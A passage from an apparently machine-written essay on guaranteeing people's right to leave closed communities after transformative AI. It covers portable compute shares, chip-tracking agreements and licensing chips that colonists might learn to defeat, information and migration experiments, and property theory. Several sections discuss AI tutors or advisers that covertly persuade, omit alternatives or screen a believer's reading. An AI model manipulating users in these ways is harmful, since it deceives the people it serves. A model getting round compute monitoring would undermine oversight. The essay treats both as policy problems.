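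The Act has gaps even for ordinary businesses. A provider may still charge a penalty for ending a fixed-term contract early and can keep its trade secrets, and several of the rules do not apply to services built to order for one customer. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed loosening the requirements further for some existing contracts, including those of smaller providers.

Two other limits matter more for a leaver. The Act lets customers move their data and software but not the machines they run on, and customers who switch have to pay the new provider for computing. A person who relied on a free allocation would therefore arrive with her data and software but no computer time to run them. A portable version of universal basic compute would need a further rule requiring the old operator to pay for equivalent time at the new one.

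The Act also gives its rights to the customer, meaning whoever has the contract. If the elders bought computing for the whole settlement under a single account, the Act would help them change supplier but would not help the woman.

### Why the chips might have to stay

The strictest limits on portable compute may come from AI safety. Plan A, the set of policies behind the AI 2040 scenario, includes an agreement between the United States and China that would keep AI chips in licensed data centres. Astral Codex Ten reports that the plan's designers expect the two countries to trace about 98.5% of existing chips. They estimate that a country that hid the other 1.5% would need more than a decade to build an AI that gave it a decisive advantage, and the agreement is meant to achieve its purpose before then.

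A few leavers would barely affect these figures. If everyone had an equal share of the world's chips, about 125 million people would together own 1.5% of them. Ten thousand founders who took their shares into space would remove about one chip in 830,000.

But letting leavers take chips with them would make cheating easier to hide. As long as every AI chip must stay in a licensed centre, inspectors know that a chip found anywhere else is a violation. Once some people may lawfully take chips elsewhere, a government could disguise its agents as religious dissenters and send each out with a few crates. Training a dangerous AI will also take less hardware as chips and algorithms improve. Astral Codex Ten warns that agreements of this kind become impossible once a university's computers are enough to train one. A colony that pooled four hundred people's shares would probably have enough hardware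 well before any one member did alone.

Even software could be difficult to move. The Data Act requires providers to hand over a customer's data promptly, but Plan A's data centres would have connections so slow that copying out an advanced model would take decades. Guards would also search people at the door for USB drives. The woman could take her letters and medical records, which are small. If her AI adviser ran on its own advanced model, she would have to leave it behind.

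### Moving the claim instead

If someone moves to an established city, the guarantor could transfer her claim and leave the chips where they are. A data centre near her destination would then serve her instead of the one that served her in the settlement. Plan A already includes licensed data centres in other countries that accept its rules, so an open city could plausibly have one. She could do almost everything she could have done with chips of her own, except use them in secret.

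The founders of a new colony would need a monitored site of their own and would have to live with the inspectors. If the inspectors could shut the site down, the colony would depend on them as completely as the woman now depends on whoever runs the settlement's air supply. If they could only watch and report, their reports might come too late. A warning from Proxima Centauri would take more than four years to reach Earth, and any instructions in reply would take another four.

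Some of the monitoring could be built into the chips. In 2024, Gabriel Kulp and colleagues at the research organisation RAND described chips that would connect only to a small, fixed group of others. The owner could run useful models on them but would struggle to assemble enough to train a dangerous new one. The team also described chips that stop working unless the owner keeps renewing a licence. Colonists would have good reason to prefer the fixed groups, because whoever issued the licences could ruin them by refusing to renew. But colonists would have generations to work out how to defeat the restriction, and better algorithms would keep reducing the number of chips a group could safely contain.

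Before leaving, founders could also trade their compute for things that nobody needs to inspect, such as solar panels, farm machinery and a large library. (Whether anyone should be allowed to sell a share permanently is a separate question.) The founders would be independent from the day they arrived, but their machines would be less capable, so they would have to do more of the work themselves and would need many more people.

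Whichever of these the guarantor chose, it would have to record the share in the woman's own name, where the elders could not reach it, and preferably from birth. Britain did this on a small scale with its Child Trust Funds, which gave children born between September 2002 and January 2011 a savings account that their parents could manage but not normally withdraw from. The children got the money at 18. In 2024 the tax authority said that about 670,000 people aged 18 to 22 had not claimed their accounts, which held an average of about £2,200 each. Many of them had probably never heard of the accounts, though nobody was keeping the money from them.

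## What must people know before they can leave, and is knowing enough?

The woman in the settlement could have a city bound to admit her and a share recorded in her own name, and still stay because nobody had told her about either. To use them, she would need answers to five questions:

- Where else could she live?
- What is daily life there like?
- Would the people there let her in?
- How would she get there, and whom should she ask for help?
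- What would she lose by going, and could she come back?

Galston's conditions for a real right of exit cover the first two questions, and Okin explained why girls in strict groups often can't answer them. The other three matter just as much, because a woman who knows all about the open city but thinks it doesn't admit strangers has as little reason to go there as one who has never heard of it.

She could find answers to most of these questions in a leaflet, but nobody can fully tell her what another life would be like. The American philosopher L. A. Paul argues in *Transformative Experience* (2014) that some choices, such as whether to have a child, change both what a person knows and what she wants, so she can't judge the result by imagining it beforehand. Leaving the only community she has known is probably such a choice. She can read that the city has good housing and no compulsory prayers,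 but she can't learn from reading whether she would be lonely there, or whether she would still mind after five years.

### A class for every child

*Archipelago and Atomic Communitarianism* relies on a school class to teach most of this. Every child, whatever else the community teaches, must take the class from a representative of the common government. It describes the other communities, offers a "basic non-brainwashed view of the world", and tells each child where to find the nearest official who takes requests to leave. The list of communities always starts with the open capital and ends with a reminder that a large enough group can have a ship. None of this covers what a child would lose by leaving, and teachers who want children to feel free to leave might not dwell on that.

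The class conflicts with Alexander's rule that each community decides how much outside information it receives, because it forces information on communities that have chosen to receive less. Suppose a charter says that children should hear nothing about life without God until they are grown. The common government must either break the rule by sending in its teacher or leave the children ignorant.

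Alexander clearly means the class to override the information rule, but this doesn't settle how far. The elders will call the government's picture of the world brainwashing, and somebody must decide whether a "basic" view includes evolution or the number of former members who regret leaving. There is also little time for the class. An hour a week, forty weeks a year, is 400 hours over ten years. A tutor who teaches five hours a day, two hundred days a year, has 10,000 hours in that time, and could use a few of them to tell the children that the visitor lies.

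Adults would have even less, since the class ends with childhood. At thirty, the woman would know only about places that existed when she was at school.

### Amish teenagers and high school

The U.S. Supreme Court faced a real version of this conflict in *Wisconsin v. Yoder* (1972). Three Amish fathers refused to send their children, aged 14 and 15, to school after the eighth grade, although Wisconsin required attendance until 16. A county court fined each father $5. The Amish accepted eight years of school because children need to read the Bible, farm, and deal with outsiders when necessary. They objected to high school because it would surround teenagers with people who prized competition and worldly success during the years when they had to learn Amish work and prepare for baptism. An expert on the Amish testified that compulsory high school could eventually destroy their church community.

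The Supreme Court sided with the fathers. It held that missing a year or two of school would not leave the children unable to support themselves, and it saw no reason to think that those who left the church would struggle to find work, since employers value reliable, hard-working people. This part of the argument depends on a labour market. If machines did the work, a sixteen-year-old who could milk cows and mend harness would have few skills that employers would pay for, and two more years of school might not help much. The dispute would then be mainly about whether she knew enough to choose where to live.

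Justice William Douglas wrote a partial dissent because the Court had heard from only one of the three children, Frieda Yoder, who said she herself objected to high school. Foster (2009), in *Wisconsin v. Yoder (1972)*, quotes his complaint that the opinions were full of talk about parents' power, although children have constitutional interests of their own. Three colleagues explicitly disagreed with him.

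Asking the children is better than not asking them, but a fifteen-year-old who has known only one way of life will probably give the answer she grew up with. She could give a better-informed answer after two years of high school, but by then the state would already have imposed the schooling her parents objected to.

Ben-Porath would avoid the dispute over children by helping adults. She suggests that Wisconsin could have granted the exemption and also set up a fund for adults, Amish or not, who had left school early and later struggled to find work. She wants the wider society to pay for this, since it gains a member when someone leaves and the community loses one. She would also support organisations of former members, who know what newcomers find confusing. This plan intrudes much less than a compulsory class, but it helps only people who have already decided to leave or who learn that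 the fund exists.

Estimates usually put the share of Amish children who eventually join the church at 85% or more, although these children grow up near outsiders, speak English and can leave legally. Nobody shuns those who leave before baptism, because they have not yet made any vows. These facts support the view that most Amish young people want the life they have.

Schooling also makes the figure harder to interpret. When the sociologist Thomas Meyers studied a large Amish settlement in northern Indiana in 1994, he found that people who had gone to public schools were more likely to have left than those who had gone to Amish schools. Perhaps the public schools gave them knowledge and friends that made leaving easier. But the parents who chose public schools may also have already been less strict.

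A guarantor couldn't tell from the number of people leaving whether a community kept its members informed. If nine in ten people stayed in each of two settlements, people in one might be content, while many in the other had never heard of the open city. To find out, the guarantor would have to tell people about the alternatives and see whether more of them left.

### Do people look when they can?

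An obvious compromise between Alexander's two rules would be to forbid outsiders to broadcast into a community but let any member look up the outside world for herself. The community could keep its public life as it liked, and nobody would have to hear about other places.

In an experiment with university students in Beijing, Chen and Yang (*The Impact of Media Censorship*, 2019) gave some of the students free tools for getting around China's internet censorship for 18 months and tracked which foreign websites they visited. Nearly half never used the tools, and almost none of those who did spent time on blocked foreign news sites.

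Some of the students also received encouragement for the first four months, first through newsletters that introduced foreign websites and then through news quizzes with small cash prizes. SCCEI's *Does Bypassing Internet Censorship in China Change Individual Beliefs, Attitudes, and Behaviors?*, a summary from a Stanford research centre, reports that their time on the Chinese edition of The New York Times rose from almost nothing to 5.6 minutes a week. American subscribers average 12.9 minutes on the paper's site. The students kept reading after the prizes stopped, and about 23% of them later paid for access themselves.

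Reading foreign news made the students trust the government less and expect slower economic growth. They were 64% more likely than students without this exposure to plan on going abroad for graduate school, but no more likely to protest. In Hirschman's terms, the information made them more inclined to exit and had little effect on their use of voice.

Chen and Yang conclude that most of the students had stayed away from foreign news because they underestimated how useful it would be. If fear had kept them away, a few small prizes would probably not have changed their habits for good. "We need to tell people where to look," Yang told the American Economic Association.

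The students' knowledge also spread slowly. When one of them followed foreign news and knew about a censored event, her roommate was 12.7 percentage points more likely to answer a quiz question about it correctly. In a simulation based on these results, giving many more students the tools would barely have weakened the censorship. Giving every student both the tools and the encouragement would have informed all students.

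This weakens the case for the compromise, because elders could safely agree to an open channel if they expected nearly everyone to ignore it. Alexander's class has a better chance because it works like the encouragement, by getting children to pay attention to something they would not have looked for.

People may also follow the outside world without wanting to join it. During the Cold War, most East Germans could watch West German television, but hills and distance kept the signal from the area around Dresden. Holger Kern and Jens Hainmueller used this difference in reception in a 2009 study and found that East Germans who could watch were *more* satisfied with life under their own government. These viewers mostly watched for entertainment. A settlement that allowed foreign entertainment but blocked information about admission and travel might look open and have very contented members.

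### Information, money and open doors

In northern Bangladesh, many farm labourers go hungry in the weeks before the harvest, when there is little work, although they could find jobs in the cities. Bryan, Chowdhury and Mobarak (2014), in *Underinvestment in a Profitable Technology*, randomly offered some households $8.50, roughly the cost of the trip, if they sent someone away to work. In other villages, they only told people what jobs there were in the cities, what those jobs paid and how likely a migrant was to get one.

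About 36% of households that received neither information nor a payment sent a migrant, and the share was about the same among those that received only information. The payment raised it by 22 percentage points, and the families at home ate noticeably better. One and three years later, with no further payments, the households that had been paid were still 8 to 10 percentage points more likely to send someone.

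Many families could have saved this small sum but hadn't. Bryan and colleagues suggest that the journey is a gamble whose odds a person can learn only by trying it. A family close to starvation can't risk losing even one bus fare on a failed attempt, so it never learns the odds. Bryan and colleagues admit that their model has trouble matching the size of the effect, since families who looked ahead could have saved up for the fare.

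This explanation matters for the woman in the settlement. Just as a labourer couldn't tell from average city wages whether he would find an employer, she couldn't tell from a description of the open city whether she would cope there. A promise to pay for her return if things went badly might do more than another hour of lessons to persuade her to go.

The Bangladeshi programme then failed when it grew. The charity Evidence Action turned the idea into a scheme called No Lean Season, which offered travel loans to more than 100,000 households in 2017. A randomised trial that year found that the offers did not increase migration. The charity changed the scheme, saw no effect the next year either, and closed it in 2019. Mobarak and several colleagues later argued that loan officers had steered the money towards people who were planning to travel anyway. A guarantor that judged its staff by the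 number of people they helped to leave would invite the same behaviour. Its staff would help confident members who were already about to leave and give nothing to the frightened ones.

Poor families in Seattle and the surrounding county were free to move to better neighbourhoods and had government vouchers that would cover much of the rent, but few moved to one. Peter Bergman, Raj Chetty and colleagues ran an experiment called Creating Moves to Opportunity, which gave some of these families individual help. Staff discussed each family's needs, searched for flats with them, negotiated with landlords and helped with costs such as deposits. With this help, the share of families who moved to neighbourhoods where poor children tend to do well rose from 15% to 53%. In a second round, the full service had five times the effect of information and financial help alone.

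The families who moved tended to stay and to say they were happier with their new neighbourhoods. Before the experiment, an observer could easily have concluded that they preferred their old ones.

In a rural province of the Philippines, Emily Beam, David McKenzie and Dean Yang (2016) gave people information about working abroad, help with using a job-search website, and help with getting a passport. The most generous combination doubled the rate at which people received job offers from abroad, but had no detectable effect on how many went. Foreign employers and governments still decided who could come, and help given only in the Philippines could not change that.

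These experiments suggest that general information leads few people to leave when something else is stopping them. It had no effect on labourers who couldn't risk the fare, and little on voucher holders who needed help with landlords. News from abroad did change people's plans in Beijing, where foreign universities were willing to admit good students and many families could presumably pay. But no experiment compared every combination of information, money and admission in one place, so the pattern comes from comparing very different groups of people.

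It is uncertain how far these findings apply to a sealed settlement centuries from now. The Bangladeshi workers left for a season, to earn wages that may not exist by then. The Seattle families moved a few miles and kept their friends and churches. The Beijing students reported plans, and some surely never carried them out. Nobody in these experiments had to give up a faith and a family for good, and someone who does may need far more than a small payment and a patient helper. The findings most likely to carry over are about ordinary habits, such as ignoring information that seems useless and putting off a frightening journey.

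Transformative AI could at least make the kind of help families received in Seattle cheap to provide. Human staff there spent many hours on each family. An AI adviser could give that much attention to every member of every settlement, but members would need to be able to trust it.

### When an AI answers the questions

The woman in the settlement would put her questions to an AI that the elders chose. How much could it shape what she believes?

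*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders in nearly 19,000 typed conversations. The humans included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the topics and had time to prepare. On a scale of 0 to 100, the debaters moved people's opinions by about 8 points and the AI systems by about 13. None of the 275 human persuaders in the first two studies moved opinions more than the average AI conversation did. When the researchers gave people £1 that they could donate to Save the Children, a conversation with an AI raised the average donation by 21 pence, while one with a professional fundraiser raised it by 7 pence.

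The systems seem to have won by making more claims. They averaged about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers made them write as briefly and slowly as people do, they made about 12 and only tied with the best debaters. People could also barely tell which claims were false. The proportion of false claims in a conversation had almost no connection with whether they thought their partner had lied. The woman could therefore feel that she had learned a lot about the open city from a long talk with her tutor, when much of it was untrue.

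But the effects faded. Five to ten months later, the shift in opinion had shrunk from about 13 points to 2.

A community that wanted to keep its members might avoid open argument and have its AI slip in persuasive remarks whenever the outside world came up. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) reports a test of this kind of influence on 3,160 people. Some used a chatbot that secretly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject arose. After eight weeks, the chatbot had moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, compared with 21 points for a single openly persuasive conversation.

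This result counts against the strongest fears about AI advisers. One point every eight weeks would come to about 6.5 points a year if the effect accumulated, but the experiment doesn't show that it would, and the fading that Hackenburg and colleagues measured suggests that it wouldn't. An adult with settled opinions and other sources of news seems fairly safe from an adviser that secretly nudges her.

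Outside experiments, AI persuasion has been weaker still. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) finds little of it in the 2026 American midterm elections. When one campaign used chatbots to message voters, only 1.7% of them replied. *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (Simon, 2026) offers a likely explanation. It is hard to get people's attention, and even harder to change their views once they have formed them.

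In the settlement, however, the elders have everyone's attention. A child can't ignore her tutor the way a voter can ignore a text message, and the lessons go on for years. The tutor is there when she forms her first opinions, so it doesn't have to overturn existing ones. It may not need to argue at all, because it could teach her accurately about farming, music and medicine and never mention that the open city exists. The persuasion experiments tested chatbots that argued for something, so they offer little guidance on what happens when a chatbot leaves something out.

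An AI can also slant its answers without anybody intending it. CITP Blog's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026) describes a test in which 160 Americans asked ChatGPT about the midterms, with and without its memory of their earlier conversations. With memory on, the answers leaned towards the user's own party, mostly through what they emphasised, but only by about a tenth of a point on a seven-point scale. Still, if an adviser leans towards what its user already believes, it will favour the settlement's faith with nearly everyone there, including people who have begun to doubt but haven't said so.

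Warnings might help a little. In an experiment covering 60 British policy questions, *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) found that a chatbot persuaded people less when they knew it was trying to persuade them, while a simple label made little difference. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) reports that a little teaching about AI also helps. Alexander's class could include such a lesson, and a guarantor could require every tutor to disclose who chose its aims, but neither measure would show the children what the tutor had left out.

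### Asking an AI to keep you faithful

Some people might not want to hear about the alternatives. People who discuss how religious communities would use advanced AI have suggested that a believer could tell her assistant to keep her faithful. The assistant might then screen what she read, steer her away from doubting friends, and find the most convincing answer to each question as it came up. If it did this so well that she never wished to leave, a right to leave would be no use to her.

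She might have good reasons for asking. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit imagined a young Russian nobleman who plans to give the estates he will inherit to the peasants. He fears that he will grow conservative with age, so he signs a document that only his wife can cancel, and makes her promise not to cancel it even if he later asks her to. Many readers feel that she should keep her promise. A believer who asks for protection from her later doubts is in a similar position. It would be odd for a scheme founded on tolerance to forbid what she most wants.

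But once one devout person has made this request, others may feel they have to make it too. In a strict community, refusing would look like planning to doubt, so elders might never need to order anyone to make the request. Parents could then ask for the same protection for their children, who, unlike the nobleman, would have promised nothing.

Optimists reply that dogmas don't last. Few religious groups believe exactly what their founders believed a thousand years ago, and perhaps few people would be both devout and far-sighted enough to fix their beliefs for good. But later believers wouldn't need both qualities if they could copy neighbours who had already fixed theirs. History may also be a poor guide. Beliefs have drifted partly because each generation misremembered or reinterpreted the last one's teaching, and an AI that compared every sermon with the founder's own words could prevent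 much of that.

One suggested safeguard is a rule that nobody may make a permanent commitment without some awareness of what she would be giving up. This would be difficult to apply to the people it is meant for. Someone who thinks it is sinful to study other ways of life, and wants a permanent commitment to keep her from doing so, would have to study them first. An official would also have to decide how much awareness was enough, whether reading a paragraph about the open city or living there for a year.

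The Catholic Church has long applied a version of this rule to its members. Under canon law, a person who wants to join a religious order must spend at least a year as a novice and then normally three years or more under temporary vows. Nobody may take permanent vows before 21, and someone who has taken them can still ask to be released. A novice learns what she is committing to, but she learns it inside the convent and is not required to try the alternatives.

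A guarantor could adopt the possibility of release without judging anyone's state of mind. It could let people ask an AI to argue with them, remind them of their promises and choose their reading, but forbid the AI to block messages from the guarantor or a request to leave. The believer would lose a little protection, but she could still leave if the AI failed to prevent her doubts. She would never use that option if the AI succeeded in preventing them.

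### Channels, visits and years away

The simplest remedy for ignorance is a source of information that the elders don't control, such as an adviser run by the guarantor. The Beijing experiment suggests that few people would use it unprompted, and the elders could identify those who did by watching who went into the booth. Requiring everyone to attend a short private session once a year would reduce both problems. Contented members could talk about anything they liked, and nobody outside would know who had asked how to leave.

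The guarantor's adviser would need oversight too, because it could talk people into leaving if it were as capable as a settlement tutor that can talk them into staying. The host community could have the right to listen to a standard version of the session and challenge any claim in it. This would be worth the effort because Hackenburg and colleagues found that listeners can't be relied on to catch false claims themselves.

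Visits would give people evidence that is harder to fake. A former member who came back for a week could say what she missed, how she spent her days and whether she regretted leaving. Travelling outside the community can also change people. David Clingingsmith, Asim Khwaja and Michael Kremer (2009) studied Pakistanis who had entered a lottery for visas to make the pilgrimage to Mecca. Months later, the winners viewed other ethnic groups more favourably than the losers did and were more likely to support schooling for girls. They had become no less religious. This might reassure elders who believe that contact with outsiders destroys faith, though the outsiders in Mecca were fellow Muslims.

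A few visitors would not inform a whole settlement. If people there are as cautious about forbidden subjects as the Beijing roommates seem to have been, a family will not repeat most of what a visitor tells them. The elders could also choose which families visitors meet.

A trial period abroad deals best with the question Paul's argument raises, because the woman would learn what the life is like by living it. The Bangladeshi evidence supports this, since families who had tried one season away were more likely to send someone again years later. For the trial to be fair, the settlement would have to keep her place open, and she would have to live on the share she would have if she left for good. If she spent a year in the city on a generous visitor's allowance instead, she would learn about a life she could not afford after moving.

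Amish teenagers get something like a trial of outside life during *rumspringa*, the period of looser rules between about age sixteen and baptism. Some buy cars or phones and go to parties. But most still live with their parents and spend their time with other Amish teenagers, so they try some of the pleasures of outside life but get very little experience of its work or its people.

It is hard to decide who must go. If the trial is optional, a woman in a strict settlement reveals her doubts by asking for it. If it is compulsory for every eighteen-year-old, a guarantor would be sending devout young people to live for a year among habits they find degrading. Losing even a fifth of each generation this way could end a small community. A compulsory trial would also demand far more than the two years of high school that the Amish went to court to avoid.

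Periodic renewal of consent would be less demanding. For example, every ten years each adult would meet the guarantor's representative away from the settlement and state whether she wanted to stay. The meetings would also reach people who took their only class long ago, and people who had asked an AI to keep them faithful, as long as the AI was not present.

Renewal will change little if members who give no answer are counted as staying, because people tend to leave things as they are. If they are counted as leaving, the guarantor will end up evicting contented members who forgot the date. The guarantor could instead require an answer. Gabriel Carroll and colleagues (2009) studied an American company that made new employees say yes or no to a pension plan. Enrolment was 28 percentage points higher than when employees had to sign up on their own initiative. Many employees had apparently wanted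 to save but never got round to it. Some of the settlement's members may likewise want to leave but not get round to it, though leaving is harder than joining a pension plan, which takes only a signature and doesn't upset anyone's family.

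## Does guaranteeing exit mean locking in a distribution of resources?

The woman in the settlement now needs a great deal from strangers. Somebody has to keep a city open to her, hold a share of resources in her name, and make sure she hears about both. Nozick and Scott Alexander wanted to fix very little for good, and the right to leave was the main thing they did fix. A critic can argue that nobody could keep even this promise permanently without also deciding who gets what:

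1. The scheme promises every person, at all later times, a right to leave her community.
2. She can use the right only if she has a destination and a share of resources to live on.
3. Usable resources are finite, and people can claim all of them.
4. If people claim them all and nobody has reserved any for leavers, later leavers can go only where owners let them.
5. So anyone who fixes the right permanently must fix an allocation rule along with it.

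Kukathas would reject step 2 because he thinks the right to leave consists only of permission. Anyone who expects newcomers always to find decent work would reject it too. Step 3 requires only that people could claim all the resources, even if they aren't scarce yet, and claiming a star is much easier than using one. Step 4 could hold even if owners were generous for a thousand years, because a woman who could leave only while they stayed generous would depend on a favour, and the scheme was meant to guarantee her a right.

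The conclusion is weaker than it may look, because an allocation rule could require as little as leaving one asteroid in every thousand unclaimed or as much as registering an owner for every star. A critic could strengthen the argument by adding that no such rule is neutral, since every way of counting people and measuring shares makes some ways of life easier than others. A scheme meant to avoid favoring any way of life would then favor some anyway.

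### What Nozick's proviso would give her

Besides his framework for utopia, Nozick had a theory of property that gives latecomers some protection. *Anarchy, State and Utopia* (Nozick, 1974) lets a person become the permanent owner of an unowned thing unless this worsens the position of people who can no longer use it. Nozick adapted this condition, called the proviso, from John Locke, who wrote that someone who takes from nature should leave "enough, and as good" for others. Under the proviso, the owner of the only water hole in a desert can't charge whatever he likes, and the owner of the only island in an area can't order a shipwrecked castaway back into the sea. The limit also covers purchases, so nobody may buy up all the drinkable water in the world, just as nobody may appropriate it all.

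This seems to help the woman, because if her neighbours own every habitable place, she, like a castaway, has nowhere else to go. But the proviso lets others leave her nothing to claim, as long as she is no worse off than she would have been if nobody had taken the resources as private property. Nozick considers that level so low that the question of whether the proviso has been breached will arise only in catastrophes, and he doesn't expect a free market to breach it.

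In space, the level is lower still, because a traveller could drink from an unowned water hole but a person in an unowned vacuum would die within minutes. The air in the neighbours' habitats exists because somebody built machines to make it. The neighbours are therefore closer to another of Nozick's examples, a medical researcher who makes a new drug from common chemicals. He may refuse to sell it except on his own terms, since he has taken nothing that his patients would otherwise have had. Even if the neighbours had also taken all the ice and rock, on this test the woman would be no worse off than if nobody owned them, because she has no machines to turn ice and rock into air.

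Nozick's framework itself adds little. According to *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, a dissenter who lives where everyone else prefers communist communities has no right to other people's help to make a different life feasible. Nozick suggests that people who join a community could get it to promise them compensation if it changes, then use the money to leave. This doesn't help someone born there, who never had a chance to negotiate a contract. He also says a nation may not force one community to share its wealth with another.

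So the framework already contains a rule for allocating resources. Roughly, whoever gets there first keeps what they take, within the limits of the proviso. The rule does no harm in Nozick's thought experiment, where the supply of worlds never runs out. But his list of ways the actual world differs from the thought experiment leaves out the possibility that other people own all the land.

### Otsuka's islands

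The political philosopher Michael Otsuka shares Nozick's belief that people own themselves, but he thinks the proviso is unfair. In *How to be a Libertarian without being Inegalitarian*, Otsuka (2006) explains that the proviso would let a "first grabber" monopolise every opportunity to get rich, provided that everyone else lived no worse than hunters and gatherers on common land. He would let people take unowned resources only if they leave enough for everyone else to acquire an equally advantageous share. Shares are equally advantageous if they would let each person reach the same level of welfare, so a disabled person could claim more than her neighbour.

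He connects this principle to the right to leave. Locke thought that people consent to a government by staying in its territory. David Hume objected that a poor peasant who can't afford to leave consents no more than a man who was carried onto a ship asleep and would have to jump into the ocean to get off. The woman at the airlock could make much the same objection.

Otsuka replies that people could consent by staying if they had somewhere to go. His principle would let anyone acquire a plot of land and live there under her own laws. He admits that many people would hate living alone however much they owned. Their staying could count as consent only if they had a wide range of societies to choose from and enough resources to flourish in several of them and move easily between them. The review of *Libertarianism without Inequality* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews stresses that he means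 actual consent from each person, unlike philosophers who ask what people would agree to under ideal conditions.

In a passage quoted by Crooked Timber, Otsuka describes a place that meets these conditions, an enormous archipelago with cheap, fast travel and more good islands than anyone needs. He thinks even a society modelled on the court of Versailles would be legitimate there if its members had freely entered a lottery to decide who became a duke and who a peasant. In the comments, he adds that people who leave would receive full compensation for everything they lose by leaving, including their social ties. Another commenter objects that no libertarian would make anybody pay for this. Otsuka answers that people who ignore such losses have not left enough and as good for others.

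Otsuka defends harsh communities more boldly than Alexander does, but he makes their legitimacy depend on a demanding division of resources. He also thinks a defensible version of his principle would make bequests impossible. Many religious communities might find it harder to stop passing farms on to their children than to let a few dissenters go.

His theory still differs from the minimal scheme in one respect. He would let informed adults in equal circumstances bind themselves for life, even to a marriage they could never leave. The philosopher Chris Bertram, who wrote the Crooked Timber post, replies that bankruptcy and divorce laws exist because people misjudge what they will want. The minimal scheme can't allow such commitments, because it guarantees a way out at all later times.

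That means keeping the promise takes more resources. Two characters Otsuka borrows from the American philosopher Ronald Dworkin can illustrate this. Adrian and Bruce start with equal shares. Adrian works and invests while Bruce lies on the beach and spends everything. Otsuka sees no injustice in the result, since each could have done what the other did. But suppose Bruce then joins a commune and wants to leave at sixty. He has already spent his share, so a guarantor would have to give him a second one or have stopped him from spending all of the first.

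### Equal shares and Dworkin's auction

Otsuka is a left-libertarian. Vallentyne (2012), in *Left-Libertarianism*, explains that all libertarians believe in full self-ownership and in some power to acquire natural resources. Right-libertarians put weak or no distributive limits on that power, while left-libertarians put egalitarian limits on it.

Left-libertarians who favor equal shares of natural resources have to say how a beach compares with a ton of uranium. Vallentyne (2013), in *Peter Vallentyne’s Reply to Eric Mack*, would compare them by the price each would fetch in a suitable auction or free market. He says that Hillel Steiner, another leading left-libertarian, and Henry George, who campaigned for a land tax in the nineteenth century, take the same general approach. He also accepts that natural resources have value only because of what people could do with them.

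Dworkin, who was not a libertarian, worked out such an auction in 1981. In his story, shipwrecked people land on an uninhabited island and want to divide its resources. Each receives the same number of clamshells to use as money. An auctioneer proposes a price for every item and keeps adjusting the prices until each item has exactly one buyer. Nobody should then prefer another person's bundle to her own, because she could have bought that bundle with her own shells. Dworkin called this condition the envy test.

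Suppose the island has ten hectares of farmland and ten computer servers. Four farmers want only land, one programmer wants only servers, and each has 100 shells. The farmers have 400 shells between them, so the price of land settles at 40 shells a hectare and each farmer gets 2.5 hectares. The programmer gets all ten servers for 10 shells each. None of them would rather have someone else's share. But if there had been one farmer and four programmers, the farmer would have got all ten hectares. How much land a farmer can buy depends on how many other people want to farm.

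The envy test isn't enough without the auction. Dworkin imagined someone who trades everything on the island for plovers' eggs and vintage claret and gives each person an identical share. Nobody envies anyone else's share, but a person who dislikes eggs and claret has been treated badly. A guarantor that gave every citizen the same amount of compute could treat people who wanted to farm badly in the same way.

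An auction is a reasonable way to divide resources among people who can attend it. The woman won't be born for centuries, so she can't bid in one held when transformative AI arrives. If few bidders want quiet land near an open city, somebody will buy it cheaply and may build a power plant on it. Some left-libertarians would avoid deciding for her by treating natural resources as joint property that nobody may take without collective consent. *Libertarian Theories of Intergenerational Justice* points out that this fails across generations, because people who never live at the same time can't consent to each other's plans. The people at the auction will have to set aside some resources for her, or their successors will have to hold more auctions.

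### Can an allocation rule be neutral?

The choice of whom to count makes a large difference too. Suppose that three communities are about to divide 12,000 plots of land. One has 900 people who farm by hand, another has 100 monks who keep gardens, and the third has 200 townspeople who live in flats. A farmer needs four times as much land as a townsperson, and a monk needs twice as much. These invented numbers give each person the following:

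| Rule | Plots per farmer | Plots per monk | Plots per townsperson |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares for each person | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Equal shares for each community | 4.4 | 40 | 20 |
| Shares in proportion to need | 12 | 6 | 3 |

If the rule also applies to later rounds, people will adapt to it. Counting by head rewards communities that have many children, or that copy digital people if copies count. Counting by community rewards communities that split up, so the monks might register as ten monasteries. Foresight Institute's *Space Development Property Rights Legal Considerations* criticises an international conference for allocating radio frequencies in a similar way, with one slot for each country, which left small nations with large amounts of bandwidth they could sell. Counting by need rewards people who choose lives that take a lot of land, and an official has to decide whether farming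 by hand is a need or a preference.

A rule's unequal effects do not by themselves prove that it is unfair. Political philosophers distinguish two kinds of neutrality. A rule is neutral in effect if it makes no way of life easier or harder than any other. It is neutral in justification if the reasons for it do not assume that some ways of life are better than others. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, Nozick argues that if all the potential rapists in a society were men, a law against rape would burden only men, but it would be absurd to call the law sexist, because its justification is everyone's right to control their own body. He says the same of property law, arguing that people who object that it leaves some richer than others must first show that it lacks an independent justification.

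He is right that unequal effects are not enough, but his critics do dispute the independent justification. Otsuka objects that nobody has given a good reason for letting the first people to grab resources keep so much.

The minimal scheme can't be neutral in its effects. A ban on killing stops a cult from practising human sacrifice, and a right of exit threatens any community that would empty if people could leave. But the scheme's justification must be neutral, because its designers' reason for having only a few rules was that they didn't know which lives were best. If they then gave out land rather than compute because they considered farming more wholesome, they would contradict that reason.

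A rule that counts each person once, whatever their religion, comes fairly close to meeting this standard. A clan that believes its land belongs to its ancestors will reject the rule, but it will also reject the right of exit, which individuals hold against their clans. So designers who already accept that right assume little more by counting individuals when they divide resources.

But the equal standing of persons doesn't settle whether a mind that makes a thousand copies of itself should count once or a thousand times, or how much of the world the designers should divide. Fried (2015), in *Left Libertarianism*, finds that "equal shares of external resources" can mean almost anything. The narrowest reading is a land tax that compensates existing landowners and shares out what remains, which would probably change little in the United States. The broadest is at least as egalitarian as the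 theory of John Rawls, who allowed economic inequalities only if they benefit the worst off. The designers would need a view about distributive justice to choose between these readings.

Unequal effects are also more serious in a permanent rule than in an ordinary law, which a legislature can change once it notices them. Suppose a permanent rule lets one way of life grow 1% faster per decade than another that starts at the same size. After a thousand years the favoured one will be 2.7 times as large as the other, and after ten thousand years about 21,000 times as large.

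### Five objections

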